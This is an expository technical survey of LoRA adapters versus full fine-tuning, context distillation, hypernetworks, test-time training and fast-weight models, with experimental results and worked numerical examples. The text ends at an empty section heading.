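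Later tests show that a poorly chosen learning rate can easily be mistaken for a weakness of LoRA. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 29,095 examples and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then searched for the best rate for both methods in the same way, using separate data, and found that LoRA's conventional rate had been four times too high. With the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%.

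The researchers didn't repeat the search on a second model, which generates text. On that model, full fine-tuning scored almost 3 points higher than LoRA. Training both versions to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised LoRA's score by 4 points and closed the gap. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found a much larger gap on procedures with many steps and branches. They trained models on conversations that followed a flowchart, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score new conversations from 1 to 5 for how well the model carried out the procedure:

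| Procedure | Model size | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 3 billion | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support (14 steps) | 8 billion | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 8 billion | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

A second judge, GPT-4.1, also preferred full fine-tuning in every comparison, though by a smaller margin. Dennis and colleagues argue that the procedures require a high-rank change. The best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43–51% of the change that full fine-tuning made, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But this only shows that LoRA can't copy that particular change, and a different low-rank change might work just as well.

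They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They reply that LoRA had clearly converged, since at rank 32 it predicted unseen conversations better than full fine-tuning did. That makes a simple training failure less likely, but the model still followed the procedure badly, so its good predictions don't rule out that another learning rate would have helped. The learning rate may also explain why the travel scores fell at higher rank. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), which trained adapters to answer questions about 99 documents, found that larger ranks needed lower learning rates and looked worse than smaller ones without them.

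*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports the sharpest failure of LoRA at high rank. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems, using the same recipe for every rank. LoRA scored 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%. Thinking Machines Lab had used the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse, after choosing the learning rate for each case. Kazakov and Javat therefore attribute the collapse to the combination of rank, learning-rate schedule, batch size and length of training. DoRA and QuanTA, which constrain the update differently, stayed stable over a wider range of settings. Their best scores were 84.0%, above full fine-tuning, but over three seeds all three methods averaged 73–75% with large variation.

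Tasks that depend on memorising many facts remain the clearest case against LoRA. *GRAFT* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to memorise a collection of scientific papers and retrieve relevant ones. Raising LoRA's rank from 128 to 256 increased the share of relevant papers among its first 20 results only from 23.0% to 23.7%. This was well below full fine-tuning, though the experiment again used only one learning rate. In the test with 99 documents, the required rank roughly doubled each time the number of documents doubled, but that result comes from a single seed, which can mislead. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), early single-seed runs suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only in larger image models. With three seeds, the researchers could not distinguish the methods at either of two model sizes.

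LoRA is also reputed to do less damage to what a model already knows than full fine-tuning does. Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming questions, then tested them on general language and science. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%, while the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, although not in every case.

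Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) disagree in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They compared models trained at many learning rates, not just the best one for the new task. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate could learn as much as LoRA and forget less, provided it used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the model's original training. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result. LoRA is therefore a convenient way to limit forgetting, but it is not the only way and may not be the best.

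### Serving many adapters

An operator can keep an adapter separate or merge it into the weights. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, but each merged adapter needs its own full copy of the model. Hu and colleagues calculated the storage needed for GPT-3, using LoRA at rank 4 on two matrices per layer. Each adapter took up 35 megabytes, so 100 separate adapters and one base model needed about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 merged models.

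With separate adapters, the server computes Wx once for a batch of requests and then adds (α/r)BAx for each request, using that customer's A and B. For a 4096×4096 matrix at rank 16, this adds 0.78% to the number of multiplications. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can handle requests for different adapters in the same batch. But caching is less efficient, because two customers with the same system prompt but different adapters generally can't share its cached keys and values.

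Merging also makes an adapter harder to remove. The operator can subtract (α/r)BA from the merged matrix, but rounding may leave small differences from the original weights. Keeping a copy of the base model avoids this. A merged adapter also affects every user of the merged model.

### Turning a prompt into an adapter

*Context distillation* trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with that prompt. The developer collects a range of questions x and runs the frozen model on them with the prompt c. The developer then trains an adapter φ so that the model gives similar probabilities without c, by minimising

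KL( p(y | c, x; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ, φ) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 when it has the prompt and 0.5 when it doesn't, and otherwise answers "no". The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It falls to zero when the adapter raises the probability of "yes" without the prompt to 0.8. A simpler version trains on the answers instead of the probabilities.

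The training questions determine what the adapter learns. If the prompt contains a rule about refunds but no training question involves a refund, the adapter has little chance to learn the rule. Changing the rule later means training again, whereas the operator could edit a prompt in seconds. But the model no longer has to process the prompt with each request, which helps most when prompts are long and requests are frequent.

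*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a closely related application, in which trained adapters let small models plan the use of software tools without reading descriptions of them. The training method, QLoRA, saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. The trained models planned better than a baseline that had the descriptions in its prompt. Rank 32 worked best, but the models lost some of their general knowledge, and smaller ranks preserved more.

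Distillation needs a new training run for each prompt or document. A *hypernetwork* avoids this by producing the adapter directly. It is a second network, with its own weights ψ, that reads a text c and outputs the adapter's numbers in one pass:

φ = H(c; ψ).

The developer trains H beforehand on many texts and questions about them, adjusting ψ so that the frozen model answers well with the adapters H produces. After that, a new document requires no gradient steps. The operator can discard the generated adapter after one question or store it like any other adapter.

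The size of H's output is a practical difficulty. A rank-16 adapter for one 4096×4096 matrix has 131,072 numbers. If H summarised the text in 1,000 numbers and used an ordinary layer to turn them into the adapter, that layer alone would need 131 million weights. Generating lower-rank adapters or reusing one output layer for many matrices reduces the number of weights H needs.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested hypernetworks with frozen Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained ordinary LoRA adapters for comparison. Raising the LoRA rank from 2 to 64 reduced the loss by smaller and smaller amounts as it approached a floor. Using a larger base model kept reducing the loss.

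### Who can still fine-tune a model

Training an adapter requires either the model's weights or a provider that will do the training. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start new jobs.

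Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The trained parameters work only with the model they were trained on, so customers can't move them to a newer one. They can move their prompts, though these may not work as well there.

Other companies have gone in the opposite direction. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced its first product, Tinker, a service for training LoRA adapters (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Developers can also train an adapter for an open-weight model on their own hardware, and keep both the adapter and the base model for as long as they like. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for the company's open-source training library TRL, explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's results.

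## Test-time training with a reset: updating weights for one case

Test-time training with a reset updates a model's weights for a single case before answering it, then discards the update. The improvement on that one case has to justify the training, whereas an adapter is trained once and used for many later requests. The correct answer isn't known at this point, so the system has to train on something else.

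### The algorithm

The system handles each case in six steps:

1. It takes the case x, such as a photograph, a document or a puzzle with a few solved examples.
2. It builds a *training signal*, a loss L that it can compute without knowing the answer to x.
3. It selects the weights that may change. These can be all of θ, some layers, or a new LoRA adapter.
4. It takes one or more gradient steps on L, which produces θ′.
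5. It answers x with θ′.
6. It restores θ by reloading the stored weights or deleting the adapter. It also clears any running averages that the optimiser kept, so that they can't affect the next case.

Unlike the weights of a frozen model, which have to handle every possible input, θ′ only has to work for one. If the steps make the model worse at other things, the reset undoes that. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) reset their model after every input because keeping the changes would make sense only if the next input resembled the current one.

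### Where the training signal comes from

The simplest training signal is the usual next-token loss on the input text, which *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes as the basic approach for language models. But one prompt is very little data. When Hardt and Sun trained a model on the first half of a text and tested it on the second half, the model began to overfit after seven steps.

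*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave test-time training its name. Photographs have no next token to predict, so the paper used an *auxiliary task* instead. The researchers rotated each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle, which was already known. The network had shared lower layers and two branches above them, one to classify the object and one to predict the rotation. Before deployment, they trained both branches together on labelled pictures. For each new picture, the system took ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classified the object using the updated shared layers, and discarded the update.

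On a set of new photographs chosen to resemble the training data, the error rate was 17.4% for an ordinary network and 15.9% with test-time training. About half of that gain came from training on both tasks beforehand, which lowered the error rate to 16.7% with no updates during use. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Many airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an airplane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up.

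The auxiliary task helps when its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the real task. Suppose the real loss has the gradient (1, 0.5) for two shared weights, and the rotation loss has (2, −1). Their inner product is 1×2 + 0.5×(−1) = 1.5, which is positive, so a small step that lowers the rotation loss also lowers the real one. If the rotation gradient were (−1, 1), the inner product would be −0.5 and the step would raise the real loss. Sun and colleagues proved the positive case for smooth, convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but in the networks they tested, the inner product correlated with the improvement at 0.93 across 75 test sets. An operator can't run this check on a new case, because the real gradient depends on the missing label.

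Another source of training data is *retrieved neighbours*, texts from a large collection that resemble the input. Statisticians have fitted models to the neighbours of a query since the 1970s. Hardt and Sun applied the idea to language models with an index of 210 million texts from the Pile, a public training dataset. For each input, the system retrieved 50 neighbours and trained the model on them one at a time, usually with one gradient step each. Training on the nearest neighbour first worked much better than training on it last.

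They measured the result in bits per byte, a form of the usual language-model loss in which lower is better. These are some of the scores for GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million weights:

| Text | No adaptation | Neighbours in the prompt | Training on the input's first half | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Source code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
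| Enron emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 1.15 |
| YouTube subtitles | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The comparison with prompting is weak because GPT-2-Large has a context of only about 1,000 tokens, so most of the neighbours didn't fit, and the model wasn't trained to use retrieved text. The scores for training on the first half are also not strictly comparable with the others, because they cover only the second half of each text. The largest gains came on kinds of text that GPT-2 had not seen in training. GPT-Neo, which was trained on the whole Pile, gained less.

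Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with 20 neighbours and found the same pattern. The smallest GPT-2's score on source code fell to 51% of its original value. A newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights also improved on mathematical text. All these results measure how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at that without answering more questions correctly.

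### Training on the examples in a prompt

A prompt with worked examples offers a more direct signal, because the examples come with correct answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) held out each example in turn to build practice tasks of the same form as the real one. If a prompt contains examples A, B and C, the model practises answering C after seeing A and B, B after seeing A and C, and A after seeing B and C.

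The method was tested on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to seven examples of a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 models on synthetic puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, the system created up to 250 practice tasks by holding out examples and by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids. It trained a new rank-128 LoRA adapter on these tasks for two passes in batches of two, or at most 250 gradient steps. The model then solved several rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle. The system reversed the rotations and flips in the answers and chose two by voting.

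To see which parts mattered, Akyürek and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a model with one billion weights and 80 puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |
| Each example trained on alone, without the others in the prompt | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Loss on the held-out answer only | 26 |

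The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but it also equates a drop of 11 puzzles with 38%, which is correct only if 29 is a count. The last version shows the value of including the other examples' answers in the loss.

On all 400 puzzles in the public validation set, the model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Starting from BARC, a model that another team had fine-tuned for ARC, the method reached 53.0%. An ensemble with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles scored 61.9%, although the paper's table gives 62.8%. The average human score was 60.2%. The ensemble scored only 47.5% on a semi-private set, so the public score may overstate its ability. The researchers had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, and the original Llama models may have seen some of them in training. The voting also adds computation that needs no training, so the rise from 18.3%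 to 47.1% doesn't isolate the effect of the weight updates.

Their other test, BIG-Bench Hard, avoids this problem because it involved no voting. It consists of 27 varied reasoning tasks in text. With ten examples per task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.5% when it only read the examples and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Training on each example alone gave 51.5%, so most of the benefit came from training with the other examples in the prompt. Scores rose by at least 2 points on twelve tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two. The score for evaluating Boolean expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. A shared adapter did better than separate ones here, perhaps because the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart and some tasks teach similar skills.

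The paper's ARC scores are now far below the record, and its own table lists a higher score, 82.8%, for OpenAI's o3. Researchers have since moved to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and on December 4, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced a winning score of 91.25% on its private test, up from 24.03% the year before. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for this year's progress.

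The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in interactive environments without stated rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard setup that lets it carry notes forward. Those notes are part of the context, so a high score on these tests doesn't by itself show that a system updated its weights.

### What one gradient step provably gains

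Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, worked out how much a single gradient step helps a simplified model with one layer of linear attention, the same simplification von Oswald and colleagues used. The prompt contains n examples, each with d input numbers and a label, and the step uses k further labelled examples of the same task.

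On a scale where always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, the pretrained model has a loss of about d/(n + d). One step reduces it by about

k/(k + d) × (d/(n + d))³.

With d = 100 and n = 100, the loss before the step is 0.5. Training on 100 examples lowers it by 0.0625, and training on 900 lowers it by 0.1125. The reduction cannot exceed 0.125, however large k is. The second factor shrinks as n grows, so the step helps most when the prompt contains few examples relative to the size of the problem.

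The limit arises because a single step can make only a rank-1 change to the pretrained weights. A model whose weights start at zero doesn't have this problem, so with enough data for a new task, zero weights can be a better starting point than pretrained ones. With 100 training examples, one step from zero leaves a loss of about 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the pretrained model. With 900 examples, the losses are about 0.14 and 0.39. Starting from zero becomes better at about 133 examples in this case.

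These formulas assume that the labels follow a linear rule without noise, that the inputs are Gaussian, and that the inputs and the pretraining tasks vary equally in all directions. They also assume the best step size, which depends on the unknown rule. Gozeten and colleagues relaxed the assumption about directions and found that, for weights of a given overall size, the step helps more when pretraining matches the new task poorly. The proof doesn't cover ordinary attention, multiple layers or training signals without labels, such as rotation. It supports training on labelled examples, as in the ARC experiments, but doesn't show how large the gain would be in a real language model.

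The researchers also tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables by reading labelled rows as context. After training on 1,000 rows from a table, it needed only about 200 in its context to nearly match the accuracy it had with 1,000 without that training. Each later prediction therefore took less computation, though the method didn't reduce the number of labelled rows someone had to collect.

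### Many updates for one hard problem

A system can also make thousands of attempts at one case if the case justifies them. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this for open problems in mathematics, programming and biology. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem with reinforcement learning. The result is the best solution found during training, and the trained weights have no further use.

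A run has 50 rounds. In each round, the system picks eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions, favouring those that led to good results but including some it has rarely used. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, makes 64 attempts from each starting point. A program scores all 512 attempts. The system then takes one gradient step on a rank-32 LoRA adapter and adds the new solutions to the store.

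Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with score R by

exp(βR) / average of exp(βR),

and subtracts 1. A positive result makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. For three attempts that score 1, 2 and 3, with β = 2, the results are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Subtracting the average score instead would give −1, 0 and +1. The exponential version discourages even the middling attempt and puts more weight on the best. The system adjusts β as it goes, because one fixed value didn't work well across problems.

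The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier result, from people or AI, and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights:

| Problem | Best earlier result | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
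| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode program on an MI300X chip, microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher is better) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
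| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set records on six of these eight problems and matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems. Independent attempts are a weak baseline, though, because they can't build on one another. OpenEvolve, which reuses earlier solutions but leaves the weights frozen, scored 0.70 on the single-cell problem.

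Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the reuse of earlier solutions and training, separately and together, on the TriMul problem. With neither, the best program took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone barely helped, reducing the time to 5,274. Reusing earlier solutions with frozen weights cut it to 2,061, and adding training cut it to 1,203. Most of the improvement came from keeping good solutions in the prompt, but reuse alone did not beat the best human program.

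The method needs a score that a program can calculate and that gives credit for partial progress. If attempts could only pass or fail, a hard problem might produce 512 failures and give the model nothing to learn from. The score also has to measure what the user wants. It does in the mathematical problems, because anyone can check that a construction proves the bound. The biologist Eric Sun, who reviewed the single-cell result, warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight. The organisers of the TriMul competition noted that the winning program's lower-precision numbers met the rules but could become unstable in full workloads.

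A run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt. That is far too much for a chat reply but little for a program that will run on thousands of chips. The user can run the solution for years without the adapter that helped find it.

### The cost of a separate update for each case

In most uses, the extra computation benefits only one answer. A gradient step takes two to three times as much computation as reading the same text, and the system often takes many steps. The ARC method processes up to 500 practice prompts before attempting the real puzzle, which takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as reading the puzzle once. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100, a data-centre chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

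Zhou and colleagues measured the delay caused by training on 20 neighbours. On mathematical text, the smallest GPT-2 took 26 seconds per test item on an older chip, and the model with 1.5 billion weights took 130 seconds on an A100. Books, which are much longer, took the smallest model 12 minutes each. Retrieval took about five seconds.

Some of this work is avoidable. Most of the gain in the original neighbour experiment came from the first 20 of the 50 neighbours. In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues replaced ten steps with a single larger one and got results almost as good. They also suggest skipping training for pictures with a low rotation loss, about 80% of the total. On BIG-Bench Hard, one adapter was used for as many as 240 questions from the same task, so the amount of training per question was small.

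Memory also limits test-time training. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Training all of them with Adam, a common optimiser, adds about 16 GB for gradients and 64 GB for two running averages per weight, plus the stored activations. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, even the model with 1.5 billion weights ran out of memory on the European Parliament texts.

Serving many users at once makes this worse, because each case needs its own θ′. Thirty-two copies of the 8-billion-weight model would take 512 GB. A rank-128 adapter on all of its matrices has about 0.35 billion parameters, so 32 adapters need only about 22 GB. While all 32 are training, their gradients and running averages raise that to about 134 GB. Each update also makes the saved keys and values useless, so the server loses much of the benefit of caching, even if every user's prompt opens with the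 same text.

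## Models built to update themselves as they read

Hardt and Sun took gradient steps on GPT-2, which had not been trained for such updates. Other researchers prepare the model in advance. They give it *fast weights*, which change as it reads, and keep the rest, the *slow weights*, fixed during use. The system usually resets the fast weights to their starting values before the next document.

### Two loops

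These models learn in two nested loops. In the *inner loop*, which runs during both pretraining and use, the model reads some text, computes a loss on it and takes a gradient step on the fast weights. The *outer loop* runs only during pretraining. It measures how well the model predicted a training text while its fast weights were changing, then adjusts the slow weights and the fast weights' starting values to improve those predictions. This requires computing gradients of gradients, because the predictions depend on the inner loop's gradient steps.

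The outer loop therefore learns how the model should update. In the one-weight model with an input of 1 and a target of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 moves w only from 2 to 2.1, while a rate of 1 moves it to 3. An outer loop that could adjust the rate would find the better one by training on many targets.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested how much this preparation matters. They removed the attention layers from a small transformer, so gradient steps during reading were its only way to use anything before the previous token. These steps barely improved its predictions after ordinary pretraining, but with an outer loop it predicted sequences of 128 tokens almost as well as a transformer with *full attention*, which can draw on every earlier token.

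### The delta rule

The simplest fast weights are a single matrix S that stores associations. As in attention, the model turns each token into a key k, a value v and a query q. It reads from the memory by computing Sq. A design called DeltaNet writes to it with the *delta rule*:

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the write. The slow weights usually compute β from the token. Rearranging the rule gives S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ, where Sk is what the memory currently returns for the key and v − Sk is its error. The rule is therefore one gradient step on the loss ½‖v − Sk‖², with β as the learning rate, as von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *MesaNet*.

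For example, let S start at (0, 0) and let β = 1. Storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) gives S = (3, 0). The next pair has the value 5 and the key (0.6, 0.8). For that key, the memory returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the error is 3.2. The rule adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes S = (4.92, 2.56). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 4.92 instead of 3.

This *interference* happens because the keys overlap. Their inner product is 0.6, so correcting the second reading by 3.2 also moves the first by 3.2 × 0.6 = 1.92. If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the first reading would have stayed at 3.

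Other rules handle the same two pairs differently. *Linear attention* uses S ← S + vkᵀ, which adds each new pair regardless of what the memory already returns. Von Oswald and colleagues' *Mesa layer* uses the S with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs so far, plus a penalty on large numbers in S that the table leaves out.

| Rule | S after both writes | Reading for (1, 0), correct value 3 | Reading for (0.6, 0.8), correct value 5 |
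|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Mesa layer | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |

The Mesa layer needs more computation, and it is still limited by the size of its memory. S holds only two numbers, so it can't store three unrelated values. If a third pair puts the value 10 under (0, 1), S would have to be (3, 10) to satisfy the first and third pairs, but then the second key would return 9.8.

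Real memories are larger but have the same limit. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text is. A key-value cache adds 256 numbers per head for each token, so it reaches the same size after 64 tokens and is 2,048 times as large after 128K. The fixed size of S is why fast weights save so much memory and why they lose details. In tests of models with up to a billion weights, von Oswald and colleagues found that their model recalled information from its context better than other models with fixed-size memories, but not as well as transformers.

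### From a matrix to a small network

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* replaced the matrix with a small neural network, such as a two-layer MLP, and called the result a TTT layer. For each token, the inner loop trains this network to turn the key into the value. The outer loop learns the matrices that produce the keys and values, which determine what the network stores. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, predictions kept improving as the context grew to 32K tokens, while those of Mamba, a competing design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16K. The main drawback was speed. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni published later in 2024, added momentum, so that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

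These layers are slow because each update depends on the one before, while modern chips work best when they process many tokens at once. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that updating in small batches often uses less than 5% of a chip's computing capacity. Later methods use chunks of hundreds or thousands of tokens and compute every gradient in a chunk from the weights at the start of that chunk. But a token then can't influence later tokens in the same chunk through the fast weights. Designers usually compensate by adding *sliding-window attention*, which covers only the most recent tokens.

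### Using the model's own prediction loss

Each TTT layer has its own loss, which measures how well that layer stores values. A layer could do this well without helping the model predict text. Tandon and colleagues instead use the ordinary next-token loss at the end of the network. Their method, TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end"), updates MLP layers in the last quarter of the model after every 1K tokens, while sliding-window attention covers the latest 8K. Each updated part also has a second MLP that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. When the model writes a long answer, it trains on its own output in the same way.

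The researchers pretrained their models from scratch with both loops. The largest had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Training was 3.4 times slower than with full attention at a context length of 8K tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place. In use, TTT-E2E processed a context of 128K tokens 2.7 times faster than full attention.

TTT-E2E's average loss was slightly lower than that of full attention at every length tested, from 8K to 128K. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with simpler fixed-size memories, fell further behind as the context grew. But most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention came from early tokens, and it was present even before the first update, when the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's starting weights can specialise in the text immediately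 ahead, because later updates will supply new weights for later text. The lower average loss therefore doesn't show that the updates retain information from distant text better than attention does.

A direct test of recall showed the opposite. The researchers hid a string in a long, irrelevant passage and asked the models to retrieve it. At 128K tokens, the model with full attention retrieved a pass key 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. For a long identifier, the figures were 64% and 3%. Sliding-window attention without any updates scored 7% and 5%, so the updates didn't improve recall. Remembering a string unrelated to the text around it does little to help predict what comes next, so training on next-token loss does little to make the model retain it.

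Other fast weights can do better on simple versions of this test. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* presents a 1.3-billion-weight model that adjusts how strongly each token within a chunk contributes. The model retrieved pass keys over 90% of the time in contexts eight times as long as its training contexts.

### Adding fast weights to existing models

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so two methods from 2026 add fast weights to a model that already exists. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use the last matrix in some of the model's MLPs. An MLP computes an intermediate vector z and multiplies it by this matrix, W. After each chunk, the method updates W:

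W ← W + η Σ vzᵀ

The sum covers the tokens in the chunk, and v is a target that trained parameters compute from nearby tokens, including the next one.

Suppose a document introduces someone named Marta Kovač. At "Marta", the write links the current z to a target based on "Kovač". If "Marta" appears again in a later chunk, the MLP produces a similar z, and the updated matrix makes "Kovač" more likely. If the target were the current token, the write would link "Marta" to itself, which wouldn't help predict the surname. Feng and colleagues prove this difference for a simplified case.

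They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with fast weights on about 35 billion more tokens and gave an unmodified copy the same extra training. Both models kept full attention. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, fast weights raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K. At 4K, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%.

Fast weights were less successful as a substitute for full attention. In models that Feng and colleagues trained from scratch, adding fast weights to sliding-window attention raised the RULER score at 8K from 9.9% to 26.8%, but full attention without fast weights scored 38.1%.

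TTT-NTP, the method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), updates the same matrix but uses a different target. The target is the vector that enters the same MLP at the next token, multiplied by a trained matrix. The vector already reflects the earlier text because it has passed through the model's attention layers. The extra training took only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens.

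In use, TTT-NTP reads the prompt and then calculates the single change to W that best fits all the pairs of z and target. If the prompt is longer than 8,192 tokens, it uses only the pairs from the last 8,192. It then generates the answer and restores W. Like the Mesa layer, it solves for the best fit instead of adding up separate writes. When Ouyang and colleagues added up the writes at this stage instead, the average RULER score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.7% to 12.6%. Common or repeated keys dominated the sum, which is a severe version of the error that linear attention makes in the two-number example.

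The researchers compared the methods on RULER at lengths from 4K to 32K. All the versions with extra training used the same data, and these are their average scores:

| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

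In-Place TTT did worse than the released model every time, but the extra training alone had already lowered three of the four scores. Compared with models given only the extra training, In-Place TTT gained 1.8 points on Llama and lost between 0.4 and 2.0 on the others. Feng and colleagues used far more training, so their method may need more than 2 billion tokens. The choice of target seems to matter, since in a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, the single next vector beat targets that combined several positions by about 5 points or more at every length.

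The evidence from real documents is weaker. On 215 multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2, TTT-NTP raised Llama's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2%. Each question has four options, so the released model did little better than guessing. Extra training alone reached 29.3%, four fewer correct answers than TTT-NTP.

### Linear attention and learning

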